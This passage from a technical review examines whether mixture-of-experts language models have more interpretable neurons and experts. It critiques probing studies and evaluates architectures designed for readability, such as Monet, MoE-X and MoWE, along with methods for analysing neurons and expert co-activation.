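Herbst and colleagues probed six MoE and six dense models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX features such as superscripts, 20 code features and 10 simple text features such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained each probe on three quarters of the tokens available to it. They probed every layer, and every expert in the MoE models, and kept the best result.

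In MoE models, one neuron was often nearly as good as many, while dense models usually needed more than one. The gap was largest at $q = 1$, and the pattern held for all four groups of concepts. OLMoE-1B-7B also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that has a similar number of parameters in total but uses about seven times as many per token. Herbst and colleagues concluded that sparse routing mattered more than total size.

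Herbst and colleagues also saw a trend towards higher scores in MoE models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%, but higher than the dense models. They suggest that if the trend continues, future models may be "inherently transparent by design".

### What a good single-neuron score leaves open

The results at $q = 1$ depend on at most 58 neurons in each model, one for each concept, whereas OLMoE has 1,048,576 neurons in its experts. A model could have one monosemantic neuron for each tested concept while nearly all its other neurons were polysemantic.

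The highest-scoring neurons could also be polysemantic. In dense models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detected compound words almost perfectly in their probing data but responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. Another neuron identified the titles of arXiv papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons for broad contexts, such as French text, that seemed monosemantic, but they considered this very hard to prove.

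A more serious concern is that keeping the best result favours models with many experts. Herbst and colleagues tested only the tokens that the router had sent to each expert, so each expert's score also rested on fewer tokens and was more affected by chance. They don't mention using separate tokens to choose the best expert. To see how much this could matter, suppose every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors. The best measured accuracy would then be roughly:

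| Model | Share that runs | Layers or experts compared | Average test tokens for each | Best measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Chance alone would rank dense models below MoE models and Mixtral below Qwen3, the same order that Herbst and colleagues reported. Real errors are not independent, so the effect of chance is probably smaller than it would be if they were. Choosing the expert on separate tokens would remove this effect, but a model with more experts would still be more likely to contain a good neuron.

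Filtering tokens by expert can raise F1 even if the neuron's activation carries no information about the concept. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the 2,500 positive tokens and 5% of the 2,500 negative ones, which gives 1,000 positives and 125 negatives. A probe that ignores the neuron and labels every token positive would have an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.67 on a dense model, where the classes stay balanced. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering, and choosing the highest F1 favours experts that receive mostly positive tokens.

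They chose the filter to measure how a concept is represented within an expert, and a neuron in an expert only processes the tokens sent there. But the filter gives that neuron an easier task than a dense neuron has. It only has to distinguish the verbs that reach its expert from the other tokens that do, while a dense neuron has to distinguish all verbs from all other tokens.

### Other differences between the models

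OLMoE and OLMo-7B have roughly the same total number of parameters, but OLMoE has about three times as many feed-forward neurons (1,048,576 compared with 352,256). Having more neurons could reduce the need for features to share them, with or without routing. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger dense models also represented features with fewer neurons on average, although the trend varied by feature. Some features, such as text in capital letters, may instead split into narrower ones as models grow, which makes a single neuron a worse match for the original concept.

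The models in the study also differ in training data and methods. Mixtral is the only one that runs as many as a quarter of its experts, so the upper end of the trend depends on one model. It has eight experts per layer, each with 14,336 neurons, compared with 128 experts of 768 neurons in Qwen3. Herbst and colleagues also ran it at lower numerical precision than the others. Any of these differences could contribute to its lower scores.

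### Controls that would separate sparsity from selection

An informative control would be to multiply each expert's neuron activations by a random rotation matrix and repeat the whole procedure. This would replace the model's neurons with new axes while keeping the tokens, the class balance and the number of experts to choose from the same. If single rotated axes scored as well as single neurons, the high scores would not depend on using the model's neurons. If scores dropped more after rotation in MoE models than in dense ones, that would be good evidence that features align more closely with neurons in experts.

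Researchers could also give the dense model the same advantages. They could divide each of its layers into as many groups of neurons as the MoE model has experts, and test each group only on the tokens that one expert received. They could choose the best group on one set of tokens and score it on another. The tests of both models would need balanced classes, or at least a comparison with a classifier that always answers yes.

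These controls would show whether neurons in MoE models are more likely to respond to single concepts, but not whether sparse routing is the reason. Testing that would require training models on the same data and varying only $k$. Changing $k$ also changes how much computation each token gets, so each MoE model would need to be compared with a dense model that uses the same computation per token.

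Two projects have trained dense and MoE models on the same data, but neither measured neurons. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, compared models with 19 layers and nearly equal computation per token, mainly as baselines for a design meant to be easier to read. Their standard MoE model ran 38 of 768 experts, or 5%. They studied the coordinates of each layer's output, the vector it adds to the hidden state. A language model described each coordinate from passages where it was strongly active and then rated how well the description fitted new passages. If $r$ is the average rating and $r_0$ the average rating with a description borrowed from another coordinate, the score is

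$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - r_0}{1 - r_0}.$$

| Model | $r$ | $r_0$ | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 0.289 |

The MoE model's descriptions fitted better, but mostly because they were vague enough to fit other coordinates too. Rotating the coordinates also made little difference in either model, so they were no more readable than arbitrary directions. Very sparse routing evidently doesn't make every part of a model easier to interpret. The result doesn't show whether individual neurons responded to single concepts, because each output coordinate sums contributions from 38 experts.

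In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a five-layer MoE model with a five-layer dense model using a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs both models' activations from one set of latents. They found 910 latents specific to the MoE model, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. They concluded that the MoE model had fewer but more specialised features, though they did not examine what the latents meant. However, the MoE-specific latents were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-specific latents less often, which if anything suggests that the MoE model's features were less specialised.

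### Clean neurons inside an expert with many topics

The neurons in experts could be monosemantic even though routers send unrelated topics to the same expert, as Lasy and colleagues found. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 for words about injuries and another is 1 for words about electronic components. A router that adds the two entries to get an expert's score will send both kinds of word to that expert. Inside the expert, one neuron can read only the injury entry and another only the electronics entry. An accurate description of the expert then has to mention both concepts, although each neuron responds to only one.

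*Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most neurons in a selected expert are nearly inactive on any given token, so different topics could rely on different neurons. But a neuron that is usually inactive isn't necessarily monosemantic, because it could still respond to several rare and unrelated concepts.

Herbst and colleagues argue that neurons that respond to single concepts make it reasonable to interpret a whole expert as one module. This also requires the expert to receive a coherent set of inputs. Probing neurons cannot establish that, because an expert with a thousand single-concept neurons could perform one task or hundreds.

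Lasy and colleagues argue that mixing topics within an expert reduces interference. This argument would be weaker if each neuron responded to a single concept, because features with their own neurons would interfere much less anyway. Load balancing and the small number of experts could still lead experts to cover unrelated topics.

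## Models built so that their experts can be read

In standard MoE models, training alone determines whether an expert or a neuron ends up with a clear meaning. Several research groups have changed the architecture to make clear units more likely. If this works, people could interpret the model's own parts without a separately trained SAE, which never reproduces the activations exactly. The changes might make predictions worse, increase computation, or do both. Measuring these effects requires comparing the modified model with both a dense model and an ordinary MoE model, whose routing may already make its units somewhat easier to interpret, as *The Expert Strikes Back* and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* argue.

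### Monet: 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary experts mix unrelated topics because there are too few of them. Its models have 262,144 experts in every layer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, each expert has 16 neurons and the hidden state has 2,048 entries, so storing every expert separately would take about 17 billion weights per layer.

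Monet stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves instead, and every pairing of the two counts as an expert ($512^2 = 262{,}144$). In the simpler of its two versions, expert $(i, j)$ computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j,$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to input half $i$, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to output half $j$, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. This takes only about 34 million weights per layer. The other version, called vertical decomposition, splits each expert into left and right halves, each with half of the neurons and half of the output.

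The router scores the two sets of halves separately, then multiplies the weights of an expert's two halves to get its routing weight. A router that selects input halves 3 and 7 and output halves 2 and 9 therefore runs all four pairings, even if only two would be useful. Each layer combines the selections of several routers (eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model) to allow more flexibility.

This arrangement gives up the main computational advantage of an MoE model. The 512 input halves contain 8,192 neurons, about as many as a dense layer of the same width would normally have. Monet computes all of them for every token and then sets most of the routing weights to zero. The 1.4-billion-parameter model needed 8% more computation than its dense counterpart, even though groups of four layers shared the same routing weights. Routing separately in every layer raised the extra computation to 29%.

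Park and colleagues also trained dense models on the same 100 billion tokens. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the vertical version of Monet scored 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points lower than the dense models, depending on model size and whether the prompt included worked examples. The simpler version scored 1.7 to 3.2 points lower. Monet also trails OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model. After training on 100 billion tokens, OLMoE averaged 50.2% without worked examples, compared with 47.8% for the better 1.4-billion-parameter Monet, which uses about as many parameters per token. The training text was different, so this gap is only a rough guide.

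In the published examples, one expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. Two different experts respond to the token "Bay", one when it begins "Bayesian" and the other in place names. The label for the place-name expert, "Bay Areas", fits only loosely, because seven of the expert's ten listed tokens are "Water", in names such as "Portland Water Bureau". Park and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how many experts are equally clear.

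### Removing subjects from Monet

Their stronger evidence comes from deleting experts. They counted an expert as specialised in a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. By this rule, about 32% of experts specialised in one of 14 subjects, and the rest were generalists. They then removed each subject's specialists in turn and measured accuracy on all 14 subjects of MMLU. They ran similar tests on three other models. The table averages their results, in percentage points:

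| Model | What they removed | Drop in the target subject | Drop in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Specialised experts | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| OLMoE | The subject's most active expert | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Dense (LLaMA design) | Specialised neurons | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 with SAEs | Specialised latents | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The damage was by far the most selective in Monet. The drop of 2.7 points is also larger than it looks, because the model scored only about 34–35% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. However, the effect varied a lot by subject, with accuracy falling by 5.5 points in chemistry but only 0.8 in law. The 4.1-point drop in engineering amounts to six more wrong answers out of 145 questions.

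The comparisons are less fair than they appear in the table. Gemma lost about the same accuracy whatever was removed, because passing its activations through SAEs itself introduces errors. No OLMoE expert met the rule for specialisation, so Park and colleagues removed the expert most active on each subject, which may be active on all subjects.

Monet builds each expert by pairing an input half with an output half, which also makes the rule easier to satisfy. Suppose an input half and an output half are each 1.5 times as likely to run on biology as on any other subject. If the router selects them independently within each subject, the pair is $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as likely to run on biology, so it counts as a biology expert although neither half would. The pair is more selective than either half, but each half also belongs to 511 other experts. Deleting the pair therefore removes only that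 combination and leaves whatever the halves have learned in the model.

The results for programming languages are clearer. In a version of Monet trained on code, removing one language's experts cut the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language, and by less than 2 points on average in the other five. Without its Python experts, the model answered one Python prompt with shell commands and another with a C-style main function, so it could evidently still write code but no longer kept to Python. Because programming languages have distinctive keywords and punctuation, this result is weaker evidence about whether experts can separate subjects that share a vocabulary.

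Park and colleagues also removed the 4.1% of experts whose routing correlated most with toxic text. The probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt fell from 93% to 77%, with no change in average benchmark scores.

### MoE-X: one wide, sparse network

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, focus on neurons instead. An MoE layer is mathematically the same as one wide network in which most neurons are switched off. If $z_i$ holds the neuron activations of expert $i$ and $W_i$ is its output matrix, then

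$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i W_i z_i = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 & \cdots & W_N \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} g_1 z_1 \\ \vdots \\ g_N z_N \end{bmatrix}.$$

The wide network has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, or 16,384 neurons in total. When two experts run, at least 12,288 of these neurons are zero. Preliminary experiments on dense models had suggested that width and sparse activation both make neurons easier to interpret.

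Their design, MoE-X, makes the selected experts sparse as well. It uses ReLU in place of GELU, a smoother function that almost never outputs exactly zero. It also replaces the usual router with an estimate of how many neurons in each expert would be active. For each entry $x_l$ of the hidden state, let $m_l$ and $s_l$ be the mean and standard deviation of the weights with which the expert's $D$ neurons read that entry. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the expected number of active neurons is

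$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_l m_l x_l}{\sqrt{\sum_l s_l^2 x_l^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1 gives about 325 active neurons and a ratio of 0 gives 1,024. The router would prefer the first expert. Without this router, two selected ReLU experts had about 313 active neurons between them, and with it they had about 166.

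Yang and colleagues tested the design on models that learned to predict written records of chess games. Chess provides a known set of facts for neurons to represent, such as whether a white knight is on a particular square. Coverage is the F1 of the best neuron for each fact, averaged over all facts. Reconstruction measures how well neurons that are at least 95% precise recover the whole board together. All the models in this table use the same number of parameters per token:

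| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, simpler version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

An ordinary Switch Transformer already achieved nearly all of the gain in coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction came from ReLU experts, which raised the score to 0.829 without the new router and 0.840 with it. These results also depended on initialising MoE-X with the weights of a trained dense model. When trained from scratch, MoE-X scored 0.657 on reconstruction, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model that had trained for longer.

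Coverage also favours models with more neurons to choose from, which is also a problem for the probing results in the previous section. In the preliminary experiments, a dense model with 8,192 neurons in the layer had a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X's. The dense model used twice as many neurons per token, and the settings may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that width can raise coverage without routing.

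Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that its experts cannot specialise independently because they share halves, and they call for re-evaluating claims that new designs are more interpretable. However, their test doesn't quite address Park and colleagues' claim, because it scores neurons and the claim is that pairings of halves are interpretable. A pairing could have a clear role even if the neurons in its input half, which serve 512 experts, do not.

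On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted about as well as a Switch Transformer of the same size, with lower perplexity in three of eight comparisons. Both beat GPT-2, but they used about 50% more parameters per token. To test interpretability, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then use each description to recognise passages that activated the neuron. The descriptions worked about as well for the small MoE-X model as for SAE latents from GPT-2, and better for the medium-sized one. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the result does not come from selecting the most interpretable ones.

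The MoE-X result is still about neurons. In the small model, expert 2 contains one neuron for times of day, another for hyphenated words and a third for repeated punctuation marks. MoE-X's neurons may be readable, but its eight experts appear to be as mixed as those Lasy and colleagues described.

### Experts with a single neuron

A more radical option is to shrink each expert to one neuron, so that the expert and the neuron are the same thing. Ivan Ternovtsii and Yurii Bilak combined such experts with a router that compares directions. They had first tested the router with larger experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a learned vector $a_i$, called an anchor, and score it by

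$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{x \cdot a_i}{\|x\|\,\|a_i\|},$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the anchor.

They argue that this makes each routing decision traceable, while an ordinary linear router is opaque, but the difference is smaller than they suggest. Dividing by $\|x\|$ changes all of a token's expert scores by the same factor, so only dividing by $\|a_i\|$ can change their order. For example, with anchors (2, 0) and (0, 1) and a hidden state of (1, 1.5), a linear router gives scores of 2 and 1.5 and ranks the first expert higher. A cosine router gives 0.55 and 0.83 and ranks the second higher. With either router, a person can compare the hidden state with the experts' vectors, but the vectors aren't labelled with what they represent.

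In models with 256 experts per layer and identical training, the two routers performed almost equally well. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing under one training schedule, and 12.52 and 12.57 under another. Three language models rated the coherence of each expert's most characteristic tokens, with the router's identity withheld. The average ratings differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The three language models classed 44–54% of experts as specialised in syntax, which includes punctuation and suffixes, and 18–37% as specialised in meaning.

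*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, by the same two researchers, then reduced each expert to rank 1:

$$E_i(x) = u_i\,\text{SiLU}(d_i \cdot x).$$

The expert reads the hidden state along one direction, $d_i$, and writes along one direction, $u_i$. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and 12 run per token.

Each of these experts reads along one direction and writes along one, as does every neuron in a simple feed-forward network. Such neurons are often polysemantic, so the design does not guarantee that experts are "monosemantic by construction", as Ternovtsii and Bilak call them. Ternovtsii and Bilak used the logit lens to find the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most. In about 15% of experts, the words belonged to one clear category, such as European capitals or cardinal numbers. Another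 8% read one kind of token and wrote another, such as verb stems and their endings, and 12% handled very common tokens and stray symbols. The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

They also tested whether the interpretable experts affect the model's predictions. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing the highest-weighted expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. Blocking an expert labelled as temporal lowered the probability of time-related words by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking a geographic one lowered the probability of place-related words by 23%. Blocking experts for cardinal numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts.

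Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control because only 12 of 1,024 experts run on each token. A random expert is inactive about 99% of the time, so blocking it could hardly have any effect. Blocking another active expert with a similar routing weight would show whether the temporal expert is especially important for time-related words. Replacing the geographic expert's output vector halved the probability of place-related words and left unrelated prompts unchanged, though the expert may not have run on those prompts.

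In a further experiment, they pushed the router towards the anchor of the temporal expert, which raised the probability of time-related words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. But linear routers allowed similar control. In a direct comparison, steering the cosine router raised the probability of time-related words by 107%, while steering the linear router raised the probability of place-related words by 293%. The model with the linear router also had slightly lower perplexity, at 32.76 compared with 33.93.

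Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that the advantage of cosine routing is that people can read an expert's role from its anchor. But they labelled the experts using the output vectors $u_i$, which are equally available in a model with a linear router.

### Giving each expert its own place to write

Because an ordinary MoE layer adds up its experts' outputs, even an expert with a clear role has its contribution mixed with others. Mankash and colleagues, whose dense and standard MoE baselines appeared in the previous section, designed Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) to prevent this. Every expert reads the whole hidden state but writes to coordinates that no other expert in the layer can use. Their language model has 768 experts for 768 coordinates, so

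$$y_i = \begin{cases} g_i E_i(x) & \text{if expert } i \text{ runs,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each expert has eight neurons and outputs a single number, and 38 experts run per token.

In a controlled test of what the separation adds, small models had to infer one of 32 hidden causes from a noisy pattern of bits. MoWE models predicted as well as ordinary MoE models, and the routers' choices revealed the cause about equally well in both. But in the MoWE models, each cause affected fewer coordinates of the hidden state, and removing one expert's coordinates damaged predictions for fewer causes.

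The table's language results are averages over two training runs, except for specificity, which comes from one model of each kind. Specificity, the measure from the previous section, is how much better a coordinate's own description fits it than a description borrowed from another coordinate.

| Model | Parameters | Loss | Specificity | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
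| Standard MoE | 364 million | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| MoWE | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

MoWE's coordinates were clearly more readable than arbitrary directions, unlike those of the other two models. They were also about as readable as the latents of an SAE trained on the dense model (0.489). MoWE predicted slightly better than the dense model with nearly the same computation, though its processing speed was 2.3% lower. Its loss was higher than the standard MoE model's, corresponding to a perplexity of about 11.2 instead of 9.2. The standard model had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation, so not all of this gap is due to making the experts readable.

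Sparsity may account for much of the gain in specificity. MoWE's descriptions fitted their own coordinates slightly less well than the standard model's (0.60 compared with 0.63), but scored higher because they rarely fitted other coordinates (0.16 compared with 0.50). In the standard model, a token that causes an unusually large update could be among the strongest examples for hundreds of coordinates, which would then receive similar descriptions, whereas a token in MoWE can affect at most 38 coordinates. Choosing the examples after scaling every update to the same size would show how much this matters.

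Mankash and colleagues also used the coordinates to change the model's behaviour. After "A right angle is 90", MoWE predicted "degrees". They copied the seven largest positive coordinate values from that prompt, increased them and added them while the model processed "A rectangle has four". This moved "degrees" from 166th to first in the model's predictions. None of 500 comparable random sets of coordinates did this.

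In another test, a detector flagged 99 of 100 requests about building explosives, and adding seven stored values then changed the next word to the start of a refusal in all 99. The same approach with seven coordinates of the dense model produced no new refusals. However, the test ended after one word, which was always "not" following "I am". Six of the seven coordinates had labels related to auxiliary verbs, contractions, negation or similar function words, so the intervention may have controlled grammar more than the decision to refuse.

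The separation also holds only within a layer. Expert 402 in every layer writes to coordinate 402, and attention can write there too. By the end of the model, each coordinate of the hidden state combines contributions from up to 19 experts and every attention step.

### Small models and unproven units

None of these designs has been tested near the scale of current models. The largest Monet has 4.1 billion parameters, the medium-sized MoE-X uses 555 million per token, and the rank-1 models have at most 84 million in total. A small loss in quality at this size could grow or disappear in a larger model.

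The small size of the experts is probably a bigger obstacle than their number. A rank-1 expert has one neuron, a MoWE expert eight and a Monet expert 12 to 24, and dividing a layer so finely may limit what each part can learn. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites the 2022 ST-MoE study as finding that the benefits of sparsity fall sharply beyond 256 experts, but that limit seems too low now that Kimi K3 has more than three times as many.

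In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak found that several ways of routing to small experts gave nearly the same perplexity. They acknowledge that this may not hold when comparing 1,024 rank-1 experts with eight full-sized ones. A developer would need that comparison to decide whether to give up ordinary experts.

*Interpretable by Construction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an architecture in development that builds on Monet and on an earlier design with single-neuron experts. Its author calls interpretability by construction "the guiding vision, not a property I've demonstrated". Groups of experts in the prototypes specialise in areas such as code and biomedical text, but the post does not show that single experts are monosemantic, that their apparent roles explain their effect on the model's output, or that the design can compete at scale. All the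 prototypes have fewer than a billion parameters and were trained for less than a day.

A reader of the post pointed out that training for prediction could move superposition from single experts into combinations of them. Suppose expert 1 alone means "dog", expert 2 alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each expert's strongest examples would look fairly clear, but neither expert could be interpreted correctly without checking the other. The author's prototypes run up to 12 experts per layer for each token, which allows many such combinations.

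The author plans to check whether pairs of experts run together more often than they would by chance. This test could raise false alarms, because an expert for hospitals and an expert for nurses would often run together even if both were perfectly monosemantic. Comparing passages in which both experts run with passages in which only one does would be more informative. If the hospital expert still indicates hospitals when the nurse expert is active, the two are not forming a code, however often they run together.

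## Whether the expert is the right unit to interpret

Describing experts one at a time will miss any meaning that moves into combinations of experts, which the reader of *Interpretable by Construction* warned could happen. A single expert can also be too large a unit, since Lasy and colleagues found that one expert usually covers many unrelated features. Other researchers have therefore studied neurons regardless of which expert contains them, sets of experts that run together, and paths, which are the sequences of experts that a token uses from layer to layer.

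Herbst and colleagues prefer to interpret whole experts, because the router sends each expert only a related group of tokens. This assumes that the boundaries between experts match real divisions in the model's computation. Researchers can test that assumption without describing what any expert does.

### Ranking neurons across experts

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhenhong Zhou, Mao Zheng and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer together. Their score for neuron $j$ of expert $i$ on a body of text $D$ is

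$$I_{ij}(D) = \|w_{ij}\|\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in D}\big(g_i(t)\,a_{ij}(t)\big)^2},$$

where $g_i(t)$ is the expert's routing weight on token $t$ (zero if the expert doesn't run), $a_{ij}(t)$ is the neuron's activation, and $w_{ij}$ is the vector along which the neuron writes to the hidden state. Suppose an expert runs on two tokens with routing weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and one of its neurons has activations of 6 and 10 and an output vector of length 2. The score is $2\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 10$. It measures how much the neuron adds to the hidden state, not what the neuron responds to.

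Zhou and colleagues scored neurons in six models on nine kinds of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each as ordinary text and as multiple-choice questions, plus code. For each kind, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. Samples of the same kind shared far more of these neurons than samples of different kinds, while random sets would share only about 6%. The overlap depended on format as well as subject. Averaged over four set sizes, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 27–44% of their neurons, while different subjects in the same format shared 13–24%.

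These sets are large. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 6.25% of a layer is 6,144 neurons, the same number as in eight experts. The neurons in a set are associated with the same kind of text, but the study did not establish what each neuron does.

The models did depend on these neurons. Removing the top 10% for code cut all six models' scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less, while removing a random 10% never lowered a score on any test by more than 16 points. However, Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had removed, so a model without its code neurons might also have failed at medicine or at writing coherent text.

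To see how the sets relate to experts, they looked at neurons that appeared in the set for only one kind of text. They called an expert enriched for a domain if the domain's share of these exclusive neurons was significantly larger in that expert than in the whole layer. For example, medicine might account for 10% of a layer's exclusive neurons but 30% of one expert's. On average, 13–23% of experts were enriched for a given domain, and these experts held 66–83% of its exclusive neurons. With nine domains, the average expert must have been enriched for 1.2 to 2.1 of them, so experts were not generally exclusive to one domain.

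### Correcting for how often experts run

A neuron's score rises whenever the router sends its expert more tokens, so the sets might only reflect how the router distributes tokens. Zhou and colleagues checked this in several ways.

They calculated how much two samples of the same domain would overlap if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons but those neurons were chosen at random. If an expert with 768 neurons contributes 192 to each of two sets, chance alone produces $192^2/768 = 48$ matches on average. Over all experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the expected overlap was 37.7%, while the actual overlap was 66.1%. The two samples therefore overlapped in which neurons mattered within an expert, as well as in which experts mattered.

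In Qwen3-30B-A3B, different domains shared only 16.3% of their neurons, compared with the 28.9% expected if domains differed only in how often they used each expert. The expected figure assumes that the neurons within an expert keep the same order of importance in every domain, so an expert that contributed ten neurons to the medical set and six to the code set would contribute its top six to both. Some of this shortfall is sampling noise, since even two samples of the same domain don't overlap completely.

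They also repeated the main comparison with two changes. They divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert had processed, which leaves the neuron's typical contribution per token, and they used only the 6 to 11 vocabulary entries that occurred in every text sample.

| Comparison | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 58–74% | 15–24% |
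| Contribution per processed token | 49–64% | 16–27% |
| Only tokens found in every sample | 72–86% | 29–48% |

The gap shrank but remained large in both cases. The result for shared tokens partly separates the effect of subject from that of vocabulary. Common tokens account for some of the neurons that domains share, but the model still relies on different neurons for the same token in different kinds of text. The link between enrichment and routing was less robust. The typical correlation between an expert's enrichment for a domain and the router's preference for it fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38 after the correction for token counts.

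These results explain how mixed experts can coexist with domain-related routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 16% of experts enriched for a domain received 40% of the router's selections on new text from that domain and 14% on text from other domains. Selection counts therefore show a clear domain preference, but 60% of the domain's selections went to other experts, and the enriched experts also processed text from other domains. A researcher who tries to describe a single expert will therefore find several topics.

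### A separate dictionary for each expert

Neurons with related uses are spread over several experts, but some evidence that expert boundaries are useful comes from Bistras and Johnson, who trained a small dictionary for each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each dictionary has 512 entries, up to four of which reconstruct the expert's output. Eight routed experts run per token, so the method can choose from 4,096 entries and use up to 32.

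They compared this arrangement with eight dictionaries assigned by routing rank, one for whichever expert ranks first, another for whichever ranks second, and so on. These rank dictionaries came in a wide version, with as many entries in total as the 128 expert dictionaries, and a narrow version, with 512 entries per rank. Another version kept the 128 dictionaries but reshuffled which expert each one served for each text. The scores below are the share of variance explained, so always predicting the average output would score 0. In the harder task, the dictionaries had to predict an expert's output from its input.

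| Dictionary assigned by | Entries available per token | Reconstructing the output | Predicting it from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, narrow | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Expert, reshuffled | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The expert dictionaries did better than the wide rank dictionaries, even though the wide ones had 16 times as many entries. All versions were trained on only 10 million tokens, so the wide ones might catch up with more training.

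Comparison with the reshuffled version probably overstates the value of expert identity. Each reshuffled dictionary learned the outputs of all 128 experts from a sixteenth of the data that a rank dictionary received. The narrow rank dictionaries also covered all the experts, with the same number of entries each, and scored 0.458.

Part of the remaining advantage may come from the small number of neurons in each expert. An expert in this model has 704 neurons, each of which writes along one fixed direction, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the hidden state's 2,816 dimensions. A dictionary for one expert therefore needs no entries for the other directions. This would also be true of an expert with random weights. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge the problem but have not measured it. Repeating the comparison on a layer with random experts would give an estimate.

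The meanings of the dictionary entries have also not been checked. Even if the advantage is real, it supports analysing each expert's output separately, but not describing each expert with a single label, because an expert with 50 unrelated functions could still benefit from its own dictionary.

### Sets of experts that run together

A layer that runs 8 of 128 experts can select about 1.4 trillion sets. A set could therefore identify a narrow kind of token even if every expert in it serves many kinds. A set could also be used across all subjects, as Yan Wang and colleagues claimed for the one they called the Standing Committee. But with so many possible sets, some will match a category by chance. Experts that are selected frequently will also often run together, even if they have nothing else in common.

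The simplest measure looks at pairs. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) used the share of one expert's tokens that also go to another:

$$\text{CoAct}(E_i, E_j) = \frac{\text{number of tokens that use both } E_i \text{ and } E_j}{\text{number of tokens that use } E_i}.$$

Most pairs had low scores, which the paper interprets as a sign that the experts are diverse. The highest score rose from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18. But every token that uses one expert also uses $k-1$ others, so an expert's average score with the rest of the layer is always $(k-1)/(N-1)$. With 8 of 64 experts active, that is about 0.11, however similar the experts are. High scores are ambiguous too, because an expert that runs for 70% of all tokens will score about 0.70 with an unrelated partner. Dividing the score by that expert's overall rate would correct for this.

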